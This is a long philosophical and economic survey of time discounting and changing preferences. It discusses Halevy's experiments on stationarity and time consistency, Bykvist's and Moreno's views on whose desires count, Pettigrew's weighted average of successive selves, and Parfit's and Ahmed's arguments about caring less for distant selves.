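The discount factor γ in their theorem can be any number between 0 and 1, because a change in u can always offset a change in γ. If γ is 0.8, rewards of 10 now and 15 one step later have present values of 10 and 12. Squaring the discount factor and the rewards gives 0.64, 100 and 225, and the present values become 100 and 144. The later reward is still worth more, and squaring also preserves the ranking of every other pair of dated rewards. So we can't tell from a person's choices between single rewards whether her γ is 0.8 or 0.64. Koopmans's framework fixes γ because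 people there trade off several rewards in one stream, and squaring the rewards can change which stream has the larger total. To say how much less a later satisfaction counts, then, we need either a separate measure of satisfaction or the assumption that satisfactions add up.

### Three conditions that economists had run together

Stationarity isn't compelling on its own. *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that it has no intuitive appeal, citing someone who likes to vary when she drinks wine. It was taken seriously because people believed that anyone who violates it will reverse her preferences. But a person can violate it without ever changing her mind. If she says today that she would take 10 now over 15 at the next step, but 15 at step 6 over 10 at step 5, her two preferences are about different pairs of rewards. She reverses her preference only if she takes the 10 when step 5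 comes.

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separated the conditions. In the table, ~₀ means "exactly as good as, judged today" and ~ₖ means "exactly as good as, judged k steps from now".

| Condition | What moves by k steps | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | both rewards | (x, t) ~₀ (y, s) if and only if (x, t + k) ~₀ (y, s + k) |
| Time consistency | the date of judgment | (x, t) ~₀ (y, s) if and only if (x, t) ~ₖ (y, s) |
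| Invariance | both rewards and the date of judgment | (x, t) ~₀ (y, s) if and only if (x, t + k) ~ₖ (y, s + k) |

Any two of invariance, time consistency and stationarity imply the third. Suppose, for instance, that a person is invariant and time consistent, and that today she is indifferent between (x, t) and (y, s). By invariance, k steps from now she will be indifferent between (x, t + k) and (y, s + k). By time consistency, she is also indifferent between those two today, so her preferences are stationary.

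A person can also satisfy only one of stationarity, time consistency and invariance. Suppose someone sets her weights once, on New Year's Day, by the rule 1/(1 + delay), and attaches them to calendar dates. The reward of 10 at step 5 keeps its weight of 1/6 and the 15 at step 6 keeps its weight of 1/7, so she still prefers the 15 when step 5 arrives. She is time consistent and no trader can profit from her, although she does not discount exponentially. Now suppose someone discounts exponentially on every date, but with γ = 0.8 in January and γ = 0.6 in June. She is always stationary but not time consistent. In January she prefers 15 in late June to 10 one step earlier, but in June she takes the 10, because 15 × 0.6 is only 9. Neither example contradicts Strotz, because he assumed that weights depend on delay alone. He called that assumption crucial, and it amounts to assuming invariance for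 the weights.

Most of the evidence that people discount inconsistently concerns stationarity. In 1981, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in a month, a year or ten years instead of $15 now. Frederick and colleagues report the median answers as $20, $50 and $100, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. If dollars stand in for rewards, an exponential discounter who wanted $20 after a month would want about $474 after a year. Thaler's results are strong evidence that people don't apply a constant rate to sums of money. But his subjects judged all the delays from the same date, so the study didn't test whether they would change their minds as time passed.

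Halevy gave that chance to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia, who could easily collect later payments because they had to attend weekly tutorials anyway. Each student chose between $100 now and various amounts a week later, from $99 to $110. The amount at which she switched to the later payment shows how much she required to wait a week. She then made the same choices about payments in four and five weeks. Four weeks later, without seeing her earlier answers, she chose again between $100 immediately and the same amounts a week later. A coin toss determined whether her old or new choice about those weeks would count. To keep costs down, Halevy paid a few students in each class from these lists of choices and the rest from parallel lists starting at $10.

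This gives three prices for each student, and comparing those prices in pairs tests the three conditions. A second experiment used a five-week gap, and students weren't told beforehand that they would choose again.

| Stationary | Invariant | Time consistent | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 41 | 22 |
| yes | no | no | 25 | 12 |
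| no | yes | no | 12 | 6 |
| no | no | yes | 15 | 3 |
| no | no | no | 24 | 16 |

In the first experiment, 56 of the 117 students (48 percent) were time consistent. Ignoring differences of a dollar raises the figure to 60 percent. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had given perfectly stationary answers at the start, so the usual test, which is run on a single day, would have missed them. Only 3 of the 117 exactly fit the textbook account, in which a person asks more to wait when the money is immediate, still does so a month later, and therefore reverses the earlier choice. In the second experiment, 5 of the 59 did.

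Stationarity still helps predict time consistency. In the first experiment, 36 of the 51 students who violated stationarity (71 percent) were inconsistent, compared with 38 percent of those who satisfied it. In the second, 22 of the 25 who violated it (88 percent) were inconsistent, compared with 35 percent of those who satisfied it. Halevy's figures don't support the "most" in Callender's 2021 suggestion that many and perhaps most people who violate stationarity stay time consistent.

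Halevy thinks that some students' attitudes to waiting changed over the four weeks because they were short of cash. In the first experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment on one of the $100 lists, and only 4 of them required the same extra payment for waiting on both dates. Other students may not have trusted the experimenter to pay, which would make any delayed sum worth less to them than the same sum paid immediately.

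In 2017 Wendy Janssens, Berber Kramer and Lisette Swart published a similar field experiment from rural Nigeria, where cash also mattered. Their 240 participants divided money between "tomorrow" and "in one month", and on the same day divided money between two dates two months further off. Two months later they made a third division, for the same calendar dates as the second. Callender reports that 43.4 percent of participants violated time consistency, and about half of those also violated stationarity. More people violated invariance than either of the other conditions. The people who violated time consistency despite having stationary preferences were often short of money after unexpected losses of income, which is a good reason to want a payment sooner.

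These experiments show that people's choices can satisfy one of the three conditions and violate another, as logic allows. They reveal less about how people weigh later satisfactions, because they offer people money rather than satisfaction itself. A student can take $100 in week 4 and spend it in week 9, or borrow against a payment she expects. If her bank balance falls, she may want more money to wait, even though she cares about her future as much as before.

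### Callender's derivation from neutrality

Once stationarity and consistency were recognized as distinct, the case for exponential discounting still needed a reason to accept invariance. In his 2021 article, Callender considered the idea that a date is an arbitrary basis for a preference, and combined it with the threat of exploitation, which supports time consistency. He called this the best case he could make, but rejected it because he thinks non-exponential discounting is often rational. Two years later he offered a derivation that doesn't mention exploitation.

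It relies on his distinction, taken from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, between neutrality about calendar dates and neutrality about past, present and future. If a person doesn't care whether an event is past, present or future, her ranking of two dated rewards shouldn't change as the present moves closer to them, which is time consistency. If she doesn't care about calendar dates either, her ranking shouldn't change when the rewards and the date of judgment move together, which is invariance. By Halevy's result, her preferences are then stationary, and by Fishburn and Rubinstein's theorem, she discounts exponentially.

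The argument fixes the form of discounting but not the rate. Each premise requires a person to keep her existing comparisons when the timing changes, but neither determines what those comparisons should be. With γ = 0.1, she prefers 10 now to 99 one step later, and she meets both requirements because she applies the same rule on every date. She is neutral about time by Callender's definitions, but Sidgwick would have said she clearly is not.

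For γ = 1 we need the stricter principle that delivery times make no difference, which Callender calls Strict Temporal Neutrality. His formula for it is too weak. It compares two outcomes that arrive on the same date, and requires anyone who is indifferent between them on one date to be indifferent on every other. Every exponential discounter meets that condition, because the two outcomes always share a weight. The principle instead requires (x, t) ~ (x, s) for any two dates t and s. If γ^t·u(x) equals γ^s·u(x) for all dates and u(x) isn't zero, then γ must be 1. But this condition is Sidgwick's axiom in symbols, so anyone who doubted the axiom will doubt the condition too. It also contradicts Fishburn and Rubinstein's condition of impatience. Economists, as Callender notes, generally want some discounting, so that future outcomes don't swamp present ones.

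Both of his premises also face objections. Strotz's example of the birthday champagne counts against invariance. His birthday was September 26, so on September 20 he would much rather have the champagne in six days than in seven, but on October 20 he doesn't care which. His preference depends on the calendar, and nobody would call it irrational. Callender admits that, on its face, invariance "isn't remotely plausible", because anniversaries, wars and financial crashes make one date different from another. One could restrict invariance to preferences about time alone, but he doubts that anyone can separate those from the rest.

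He prefers the philosopher Katie Steele's 2021 reply, which puts calendar preferences into the rewards. Suppose champagne on a man's birthday has a reward of 10 and champagne on any other day has a reward of 3. On September 20 he compares 10γ⁶ with 3γ⁷, and on October 20 he compares 3γ⁶ with 3γ⁷. The weights are the same both times, and the birthday affects only the rewards. Strotz's own formula also lets the score for consumption vary with the date.

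Under this solution, however, invariance no longer excludes anybody. Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays, can describe his operation as "pain on a Monday" and give it a lower score, and his weights will look as regular as anyone's. If any concern with dates can go into the rewards, the argument for exponential discounting depends on time consistency alone. Callender welcomes this because he thinks the real worry is about preferences that reverse as time passes.

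Callender concedes that the argument from time consistency may hold only for people whose preferences are stable. People change, and he sees nothing obviously irrational in having gone from chocolate ice cream to coffee. The restriction is a large one, because a change in taste can reverse a preference even without discounting. Suppose a person weights all times equally (γ = 1). On the first of the month she scores a dinner on the 14th at 6 and a concert on the 15th at 10, so she plans to go to the concert. By the 14th she has lost interest in the music and scores the concert at 4, so she goes to the dinner instead. A trader could charge her for switching both times, just as he could charge the person with weights of 1/(1 + delay). If reversing a preference and being charged for it were enough to make uneven discounting irrational, it would also be irrational to lose interest in a kind of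 music.

Steele's method doesn't help here. It treats champagne on a birthday and champagne on another day as different outcomes, but the concert on the 15th is a single outcome, which the person scores at 10 on the first of the month and at 4 on the 14th. Strotz's theorem excludes such cases, because his formula lets tastes vary from date to date only if the person gives each date's consumption the same score whenever she considers it. She could meet that requirement by scoring the concert at 4 from the start, because that is what she will think of it when the evening comes. She would then be consistent, but she would have to give her present enthusiasm for the concert no weight.

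## Whose desires count when they change, 1970 to 2025

If the concertgoer scores the evening at 4 because that is what she will think of it when it comes, she is taking a side in a dispute over an example the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave in 1970. Nagel imagined someone who, when young, prefers a life of adventure to the quiet life he expects to lead later. When he is old, he prefers the quiet life and thinks less of his adventures. Suppose he has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. The dispute is about which period was better for him.

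Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, sets out such cases in a table. Each row stands for a time at which the person has desires, and each column for a time that those desires are about. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, fills in Nagel's case with these numbers:

| | About his adventurous youth | About his quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Desires of the young self | 10 | −5 |
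| Desires of the old self | −3 | 7 |

### Three ways to score a period

Bykvist distinguishes three rules for turning the table into a value for each period. We can add up the desires the person has during a period, whatever time those desires are about. We can add up all the desires he ever has about a period. Or we can count only his *concurrent desires*, the ones he has about a period during that period.

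| What counts | Value of youth | Value of old age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires held in the period | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 | 9 |
| All desires about the period | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 | 9 |
| Concurrent desires only | 10 | 7 | 17 |

An ordinary sum of momentary satisfactions counts only concurrent desires. At each step it adds one number, which measures how satisfied the person is at that step with what is happening then. With γ = 1, the return is 17. This total excludes the −5 and the −3, although the principle of equal weighting gives no reason to exclude them. Counting all four numbers equally would give 9.

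Whether we count only concurrent desires or all four can change which life scores best, even though both methods treat youth and old age alike. Suppose the same man could have led a moderately active life throughout, and both his younger and older selves would have rated each period at 4. This life scores 8 if only concurrent desires count, well below the original life's 17. It scores 16 if all four desires count, well above the original life's 9.

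Other positions fall in between. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats one person's successive selves as a group with conflicting interests, and assumes as a benchmark that each self is indifferent to its past. This assumption would remove the −3 and keep the −5, for a total of 12. It is convenient because nobody can choose her own past, so her choices reveal little about what she now wants it to have been, though such desires can still be real.

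The two rules that use all four numbers give the same total only because there is no discounting (γ = 1). If γ is 0.5 per period, grouping the desires by when the man has them gives 5 + 2 = 7, and grouping them by the period they are about gives 7 + 1 = 8. Someone who discounts therefore has to decide whether to discount a satisfaction according to when the man has the desire or when the desired event happens.

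### Bykvist's argument for concurrent desires

One might say that Nagel's question has no single answer, because the adventurous period is better by the young man's desires and the quiet one is better by the old man's. Bykvist thinks this gives up too much, because we could then never say whether someone's life is getting better or worse. He prefers a standard that gives the same answer at every date. His view, *diagonalism*, judges each time by the desires the person has at that time, which lie on the diagonal of the table.

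He adds that a time can be good for a person only if it "resonates" with her then. If a year doesn't appeal to her while she lives through it, having looked forward to it doesn't make it good for her. Diagonalism also works when a person cannot grasp other parts of her life. A child may be too young to have any view of adulthood, and the adult may have forgotten childhood, but we can still compare how she felt about each period while she was living it.

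Moreno reports two further cases that Bykvist uses against the other rules:

| | Young self: youth, old age | Old self: youth, old age | Rule that finds no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires improve with age | −2, −4 | 2, 4 | all desires about the period |
| Old age always looks better | −2, 2 | −4, 4 | desires held in the period |

In both cases the person dislikes his youth while he is young and likes his old age while he is old. Bykvist thinks the person's life has clearly improved. But adding up all desires about each period gives 0 for both periods in the top row, and adding up the desires held in each period gives 0 for both periods in the bottom row. Counting only concurrent desires gives −2 for youth and 4 for old age.

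The argument depends mostly on these cases and the point about resonance. The wish for a stable standard doesn't favor diagonalism over the other two rules, since they also give each period one value that never changes. Missing desires don't favor it either, if a blank in the table adds nothing. Bykvist also restricts his claim to how good each time is. According to Moreno, he allows that desires about other times may affect the value of a life as a whole without adding to the value of any one time. An ordinary return can't include such an effect, because every reward in it belongs to some step.

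### Moreno's distinction between actual and counterfactual desires

Moreno thinks diagonalism seems right because we misread the numbers that lie off the diagonal. Suppose a young woman loves grapes and knows that she will dislike them when she is old. If we ask her to rate having grapes in old age, she may give a high number, but she probably means that she would enjoy the grapes if she had them now. She doesn't care whether her older self has any. Her desire is *counterfactual*, and nothing that happens in her old age will satisfy or frustrate it. When all desires about other times are like this, the selves don't disagree, and only the diagonal matters.

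Nagel's young man may instead have an *actual* desire about his old age. He may mind now that he will end up living quietly. In that case, Moreno argues, the −5 represents a real frustration, and it is arbitrary to leave it out merely because the thing he minds happens later. The concertgoer's 10 can be read in both ways. If it means that she would love to hear the music tonight, it doesn't measure any desire about an evening two weeks away, and 4 is the right score for that evening. If she wants to be in the hall on that later evening whether or not she enjoys it, perhaps because a friend is playing, the 10 represents a real desire about that evening.

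Moreno also thinks that "which period was better?" combines two questions. One is how well off someone is at a time, which depends on all the desires he has then. The other is how good a period is for him, which depends on all the desires he ever has about it. In the case where old age always looks better, the man is equally well off in both periods, at 0 in each, because hope consoled him when he was young and regret troubles him now. But old age is the better period for him, by 6 to −6. So Moreno can agree that the man's life improved in one sense.

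Her reply shows that we cannot exclude desires about other times simply by definition. The drawback is that, under Moreno's rule, the young man who wrongly expects an adventurous old age is worse off at 20 because of his quiet life at 70, even though he doesn't know about it and feels no distress. The same problem arises in one of her own examples, where a friend who wants to comfort someone when he is worst off should look for the time when his desires are least satisfied. The person will need comfort only if he knows or believes that his desires are unsatisfied. There is good reason to keep to the diagonal if well-being is a matter of how life feels, but the diagonal leaves out too much if well-being is a matter of getting what one wants, whether or not one knows it.

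### Desires that a person has given up

Parfit wrote in 1984 that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. The philosopher Richard Hare described a boy who wants to drive trains. Later, when he is about to start a doctorate in Greek literature, he unexpectedly gets a job offer as an engine driver. If only concurrent desires count, the old ambitions count for nothing in either case. Richard Brandt, another philosopher, agreed, and thought it would be strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago.

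Brandt's view is easiest to accept in the case of the trains. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) helps explain why by distinguishing desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. A person with a conditional desire wants something for the future only if she will still want it then. A boy's wish to drive trains is plausibly like this, so once it has gone there is nothing left to satisfy. But people's ideals are usually unconditional. Someone who wants to be honest later in life wants this even if she will by then be dishonest and no longer care. Parfit described his wish to be a poet as unconditional, so it remains a problem for Brandt's view.

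In the 2018 draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book published in 2019, Pettigrew argues that a person may give some weight to desires they no longer have. His character Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She practiced when she would rather have seen her friends, and she studied hard so that she could support herself. Two weeks after losing interest in music and taking up particle physics, she is invited to join a band and offered a place to study physics on the same day. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her and hoped she would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let that hope influence her. Pettigrew thinks it is just as reasonable for Blandine to consider the earlier selves whose sacrifices won her the place in physics. He goes on to argue that such sacrifices can create an obligation.

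The two cases differ because the grandmother died still hoping, whereas Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew answers that if we think of a person as a group of successive selves, each earlier Blandine also ceased to exist with her desires intact. That answer will not persuade anyone who thinks Blandine is one person, entitled to drop her own project.

Pettigrew rejects a better-known example that Brandt attributed to Parfit and James Griffin. A lifelong atheist is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If we think he shouldn't call one, that may seem to show that his past values count. Pettigrew suspects that the man's values have not changed, and that fear is tempting him to act against them. To test this, he imagines an atheist who converts after days spent in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. Hardly anyone would object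 to her calling a priest. The different reactions suggest that people judge by whether the new desire is genuine and give little weight to the old one.

Parfit's most famous case of this kind concerns a young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that he will grow conservative with age, he makes his wife promise not to revoke the document, even if he asks her to. Years later he has grown conservative and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it, but Parfit argues that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, someone else. On this view, the claims of a later self depend on how closely he is connected to the earlier one.

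The case is persuasive, but it may not show much about the nobleman's own good. His wife gave her word and the peasants need the land, so she could be right to refuse even if he would now be better off with the estate. In Pettigrew's version, which has no promise, Fernando can bind himself today to give a tenth of his pension to charity, although he knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself. But other people benefit in this case too, which may explain why binding himself seems right. Parfit's abandoned poems are a better test because they concern mainly his own life, and there the intuitive case for satisfying the old desire is much weaker.

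### Choices that create the desires that judge them

The problem is harder when the choice itself changes a person's desires than when age or circumstance does. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that if he marries he will prefer being unmarried, and that if he stays unmarried he will prefer being married. In the 2007 paper, Bykvist explains that marriage would give him high ideals that his own marriage fails to meet. The same paper describes a philosopher who is choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he picks.

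We can put these cases in a table like Nagel's, with possible lives instead of times. A and B are the two lives, and the numbers are Bykvist's.

| | If he lives A, he rates A and B | If he lives B, he rates A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Glad of either choice | 0, −2 | 6, 8 |
| Sorry about either choice | −2, 0 | 8, 6 |
| Prefers A either way | 0, −2 | 8, 6 |

Bykvist uses the bottom row to show that two attractive principles conflict. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if he would favor it while leading it. He would rate B at 6 while leading it and A at 0 while leading it, so B is good for him and A is not, and A cannot be better than B. The second is that A is better for him than B if he would prefer A whichever life he led. He would prefer A in both cases, so A is better for him.

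Bykvist gives up the principle about preferences. In his view, a person's feelings about a life count only while he is leading it, which is the diagonal applied to possible lives instead of times. So Bykvist compares 0 with 6 and favors B. In the marriage case he compares −2 with 6 and again favors B, even though the person will then wish he had chosen A.

Considering only fully informed desires, as Rawls did, doesn't remove the problem, because marriage or a career can change those too. Bykvist allows that information helps when a desire is conditional. A bachelor who wants to be married only if he will enjoy it can drop the desire once he learns that he won't. But if he wants to marry because he thinks marriage is sacred, learning that he will come to dislike it may not change his mind.

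Bykvist's solution also explains why the tempting argument "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it" fails. Pettigrew's character Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about 40. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she had it rather than another. But she would then be comparing the two lives using only the desires she has in one of them. Her gladness doesn't show that this life is as good by the desires she has in it as the other life would be by the desires she would have in that one.

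People can also come to approve of how their desires were changed. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child. The man comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it. By his concurrent desires, the adoption may have been good for him. He still seems to have been wronged, and his approval is poor evidence that he wasn't, because the manipulation produced it. The same difficulty arises in formal models with a changing reward function, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes when it questions whether to trust the judgments of future selves.

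### Three answers that Pettigrew rejects

In his book, Pettigrew asks which desires should guide a person's decision when their desires change. He considers four answers and defends the last, a weighted average.

According to the *unchanging utility* solution, desires only seem to change. Someone who thinks that only pleasure counts would say this of Callender's switch to coffee ice cream. If a man enjoys lemon sorbet most on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream most on Fridays, he should choose chocolate when he orders on Monday for Friday. Pettigrew recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother objected that he would then end up eating something he hated.

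Pettigrew accepts this analysis for ice cream and broccoli. Extending it to careers and ideals requires something that the person wants throughout, and the best candidate is getting whatever she wants at the time. The solution then amounts to adding up the satisfactions of concurrent desires. This leaves out desires like those of his character Chinara. While she writes her novel, she cares greatly about having written one and not at all about the writing, and she stops caring as soon as she finishes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each of three years she rates having a finished novel at 10 and that year's writing at 0, and that she rates the novel at 0 once it exists. The concurrent total is 0, so even a small drawback would make the project a mistake. But it hardly seems irrational to spend three years working toward what one most wants.

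The *utility of utility* solution, which Pettigrew traces to the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, relies on higher-order desires, which are desires about desires. Someone who values only seriousness may wish that he valued frivolity a little more, and that wish gives him a reason to spend time with a more playful friend. But higher-order desires often change along with the others. A happily childless person may be content to want a childless life, and after adopting she may be equally content to want to be a parent, so her earlier and later higher-order desires conflict. Even when higher-order desires stay the same, Pettigrew sees no reason to give them priority. Someone who wishes she liked opera but doesn't could remove the conflict by learning to like it or by dropping the wish.

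The *one true utility* solution treats desires as opinions about what is objectively valuable. Effie, who is 20, is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. At 30 she will be 90 percent confident of one figure or the other, and will value it at either 8.2 (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1) or 1.8 (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1). She thinks these two valuations are equally likely, so her expected future valuation is also 5. Her present and future selves don't conflict, because her present valuation is already the average of those she may come to hold.

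This works well if there are facts for Effie to learn. In other cases a person can predict which way her opinion will move, and then she has to ask whether she will be learning something or merely changing. Someone who has just eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms, for example, shouldn't adopt now the beliefs she expects to have in ten minutes. Pettigrew's main objection is that the solution needs too many facts. Most people accept that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but it is much less plausible that there is a fact about whether physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much.

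### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat the selves at different times as members of a group and average their scores. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the scores that the selves within a given life assign to that life, its score for the purpose of deciding is

U(life) = α₁u₁(life) + α₂u₂(life) + … + αₙuₙ(life)

where the weights α add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person takes the expected value of U, using her present beliefs about what will happen. Pettigrew doesn't average beliefs, because all the selves are trying to get at the same truth and the present self can use whatever she knows about the others' opinions. He thinks desires have no such common target, so a self whose desires the person ignored would have grounds for complaint.

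Each self scores the whole life, so desires about other times count. If Nagel's two selves score the life by adding their ratings of the two periods, the young self gives it 5 and the old self 4, and the average lies between them. The weights α apply to the time of the desire, whereas the discount factor γ applies to the time of the event, so a person can have γ = 1 and still give her future desires no weight.

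Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. At present she values conformity slightly more than directing herself, and conservation work suits her better. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplace, and if she joins the police she will come to value conformity much more and will like the job. Pettigrew invents some numbers. Her present self rates the police life at 3 and the conservation life at 5. If she chooses conservation, her later self will still rate it at 5. If she chooses the police, her later self will rate that life at 10. Ignoring her past selves, the averages are:

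| Weight of present desires | Weight of later desires | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 5 | conservation |
| 5/7 | 2/7 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5 | police |

She should join the police if all that matters is how well each career would satisfy the desires she has while pursuing it, and the same would be true if her later rating were 5.1. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to her present values, since hardly anyone who values something would give it up for so small a gain. But if only her present desires counted, she could never have a reason to outgrow them unless those desires themselves gave her one. The average allows for both considerations. With a later rating of 5.5, she would choose the police only if her later desires had more than 80 percent of the weight.

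As a police officer, she would rate the conservation life at 1, but that number isn't used in the calculation. Pettigrew agrees with Bykvist that it doesn't matter how a person would judge a life she isn't leading, at least when her choice determines which self will exist.

### Comparing the selves and setting the weights

The calculation assumes that a 10 from one self means twice as much as a 5 from another. Standard decision theory gives no basis for this, because a self's utilities still represent the same desires if we multiply them all by a positive constant or add a constant to them all. If we halve the ratings of Aneri's later police self, she rates the police life at 5 and conservation at 0.5. Her desires haven't changed, but with equal weights the police life now averages 4, so by this calculation she should choose conservation.

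We cannot avoid the problem by using only the order in which each self ranks the options. Pettigrew gives an example with two groups of three voters, who could equally be three selves:

| | Scores for option a | Scores for option b | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 10, 4, 7 | 1, 5, 3 | 7 and 3 |
| Other group | 5, 1, 6 | 4, 10, 4 | 4 and 6 |

In both groups two members prefer a and one prefers b, in the same positions, so any method that uses only rankings must treat the groups alike. But in the second group, the two who prefer a do so only slightly, while the one who prefers b does so strongly.

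So Pettigrew needs a common scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining oneself in each of their positions, but this is hardest in the cases that matter most, such as when a childless person tries to imagine caring like a parent. Another proposal sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But a man who imagined ever more horrible tortures would then raise the value he gets from a lemon ice cream, because it would be further above the bottom of his scale. Aneri also cannot anchor the scale on something she values as much as before, such as eating chocolate ice cream. Each outcome she rates is a whole life that includes a career, and her rating of every such life shifts when her view of the career does.

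Pettigrew settles on comparing differences between ratings. Aneri might judge, after joining the police, that her rating of a certain life has risen by exactly the gap between her old ratings of that life and another. Two such judgments fix both the unit and the zero point. She needs the zero point because her police self exists in only one of the two futures, so adding 3 to all that self's ratings would raise the average for the police life and leave the conservation life unchanged. The method is coherent, but she has to remember how strongly she wanted things before she changed, or predict how strongly she will want them afterward, and it offers no independent way to check either.

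Pettigrew also concedes that the average can rank two options differently depending on how finely we describe their outcomes. His remedy is to include in the descriptions everything that any of the selves will ever care about, which would be hard for someone choosing a career at 20.

Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights, and offers considerations for a person to reflect on, such as sacrifices that earlier selves made. Equal weights would often make the longest-lasting desires decisive, though they might seem the natural extension of Sidgwick's principle from events to desires. Suppose Aneri gives equal weight to her present year and to each of forty years in the police, and rates that life at 3 now and at 5.5 in every later year. The average is about 5.4, and on these weights she should join, although the gain is slight and her present self dislikes the prospect. Pettigrew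 denies that rationality requires equal weights, because a person who had to follow them could become alienated from her own decisions.

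## Caring less about later and past selves, 1982 to 2025

A person may feel alienated from a decision that gives an equal say to a self forty years away, because she has so little in common with that self. Parfit (1982) argued in *Personal Identity and Rationality* that, for the same reason, she may also give that self's pleasures and pains less weight. His argument is about the weight given to each time, so it would apply even if all her selves agreed on what every moment is worth.

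### Parfit's argument from weakening connections

Parfit thought most people believe that being the same person over time is a deep, separate fact that holds either completely or not at all. He believed it consists in more ordinary facts. A woman today is connected to herself next year by the memories she will still have, the intentions she will carry out, and the beliefs, desires and character traits she will keep. Parfit compared people to nations. Once we know how far a country's population, territory, culture and politics have continued, there is nothing left to find out about whether it is still the same nation.

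His argument runs as follows:

1. A person has reason to be specially concerned about her future because it is hers.
2. What makes it hers is that psychological connections, or chains of them, link her now to herself later.
3. The connections come in degrees, and over longer periods they are usually fewer and weaker.
4. A person can rationally give an important relation less weight where it is weaker.
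5. So it is not irrational for her to care less about the parts of her future to which she is now less closely connected.

Step 4 is hard to deny, since almost everyone thinks a weaker friendship matters less than a close one. It only permits unequal concern, and Parfit allowed that connections in actual lives may always be strong enough to make equal concern reasonable too. But Sidgwick's principle requires equal concern, so the permission is enough to refute it.

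The natural objection is that all of a person's future is equally her future. Parfit answered that all of a man's relatives are equally his relatives, including distant cousins and, given Darwin's theory of common descent, the birds outside his window, but it doesn't follow that he should leave the birds as much money as his children. This answer relies on step 2. Someone who thinks identity is a further, all-or-nothing fact can insist that the woman of 70 will be fully the same person, however little she remembers. Parfit assumed his view of identity in this paper without defending it, so the argument has little force for anyone who rejects that view.

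Parfit's discounter cares less about her later self when she expects to be less closely connected to it, whereas Proximus cares less about a pain merely because it comes later. Parfit was willing to grant that lateness alone is no reason to care less. On his view, a girl of 15 who expects to be a very different person at 25 may discount those ten years heavily, while a monk of 50 who expects to stay much the same may not discount the next ten at all. Parfit thought this kind of discounting would seldom affect the near future, because a person's connections to herself in five minutes are not significantly closer than those to herself in five days, and perhaps not closer than those to herself in five years, though they are closer than those to herself in fifty years.

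A young man who feels little connection to his old age may spend money that would have brought him greater benefits later. This is against his own interests, and Parfit deplored it, but accepted that he could no longer call it irrational. He suggested that we might have to call it immoral instead, even though the man himself bears the burden.

### Ahmed's objection

*Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed 2018) argues that anyone who follows Parfit will end up with the wrong kind of weights, because connections fade at different speeds. The memory of scratching one's nose may last a few minutes, while a cautious temperament may persist for decades. Ahmed compares this to a lump made of equal numbers of polonium and uranium atoms. The polonium soon decays, and after that the lump changes very slowly. In the same way, a person's connection to her present self falls quickly at first and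 then more and more slowly, so the weights don't shrink by a constant proportion. If her weights depend only on delay, Strotz's theorem implies that she will not keep to her plans.

Pettigrew explains the point with a minute, an hour and a year. As an invented example, suppose that fleeting memories make up 40 percent of a woman's connection to herself and lasting traits make up 60 percent. She loses a tenth of the remaining memories every minute and a tenth of the traits every year, and she gives each later self a weight equal to the connection that is left.

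| Delay | Memories left | Traits left | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 100% | 0.60 |
| 1 year and 1 minute | 0% | 90% | 0.54 |
| 1 year and 1 hour | 0% | 90% | 0.54 |

Delaying a reward by 59 minutes reduces its weight by more than a third if the delay begins a minute from now, but by almost nothing if it begins a year and a minute from now.

A trader can use this to take advantage of her. Suppose she is due a reward of 60 at each of the two later times. Today he offers to take 20 from the earlier reward and add 24 to the later one. She accepts, because she now gives the two times the same weight. A year later, with the first reward a minute away, he offers to add 19 to it in return for 30 from the second. If she still assigns weights by the same rule, the gain is worth 18.2 to her and the loss 18.0, so she accepts again.

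| | Earlier reward | Later reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After today's trade | 40 | 84 |
| After the trade a year later | 59 | 54 |

She ends up with less at both times. Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help her if it will come whatever she does today. She knows she will accept it, so refusing the first trade would leave her with 79 and 30. By her present weights, this is worse than the 59 and 54 she gets by making both trades.

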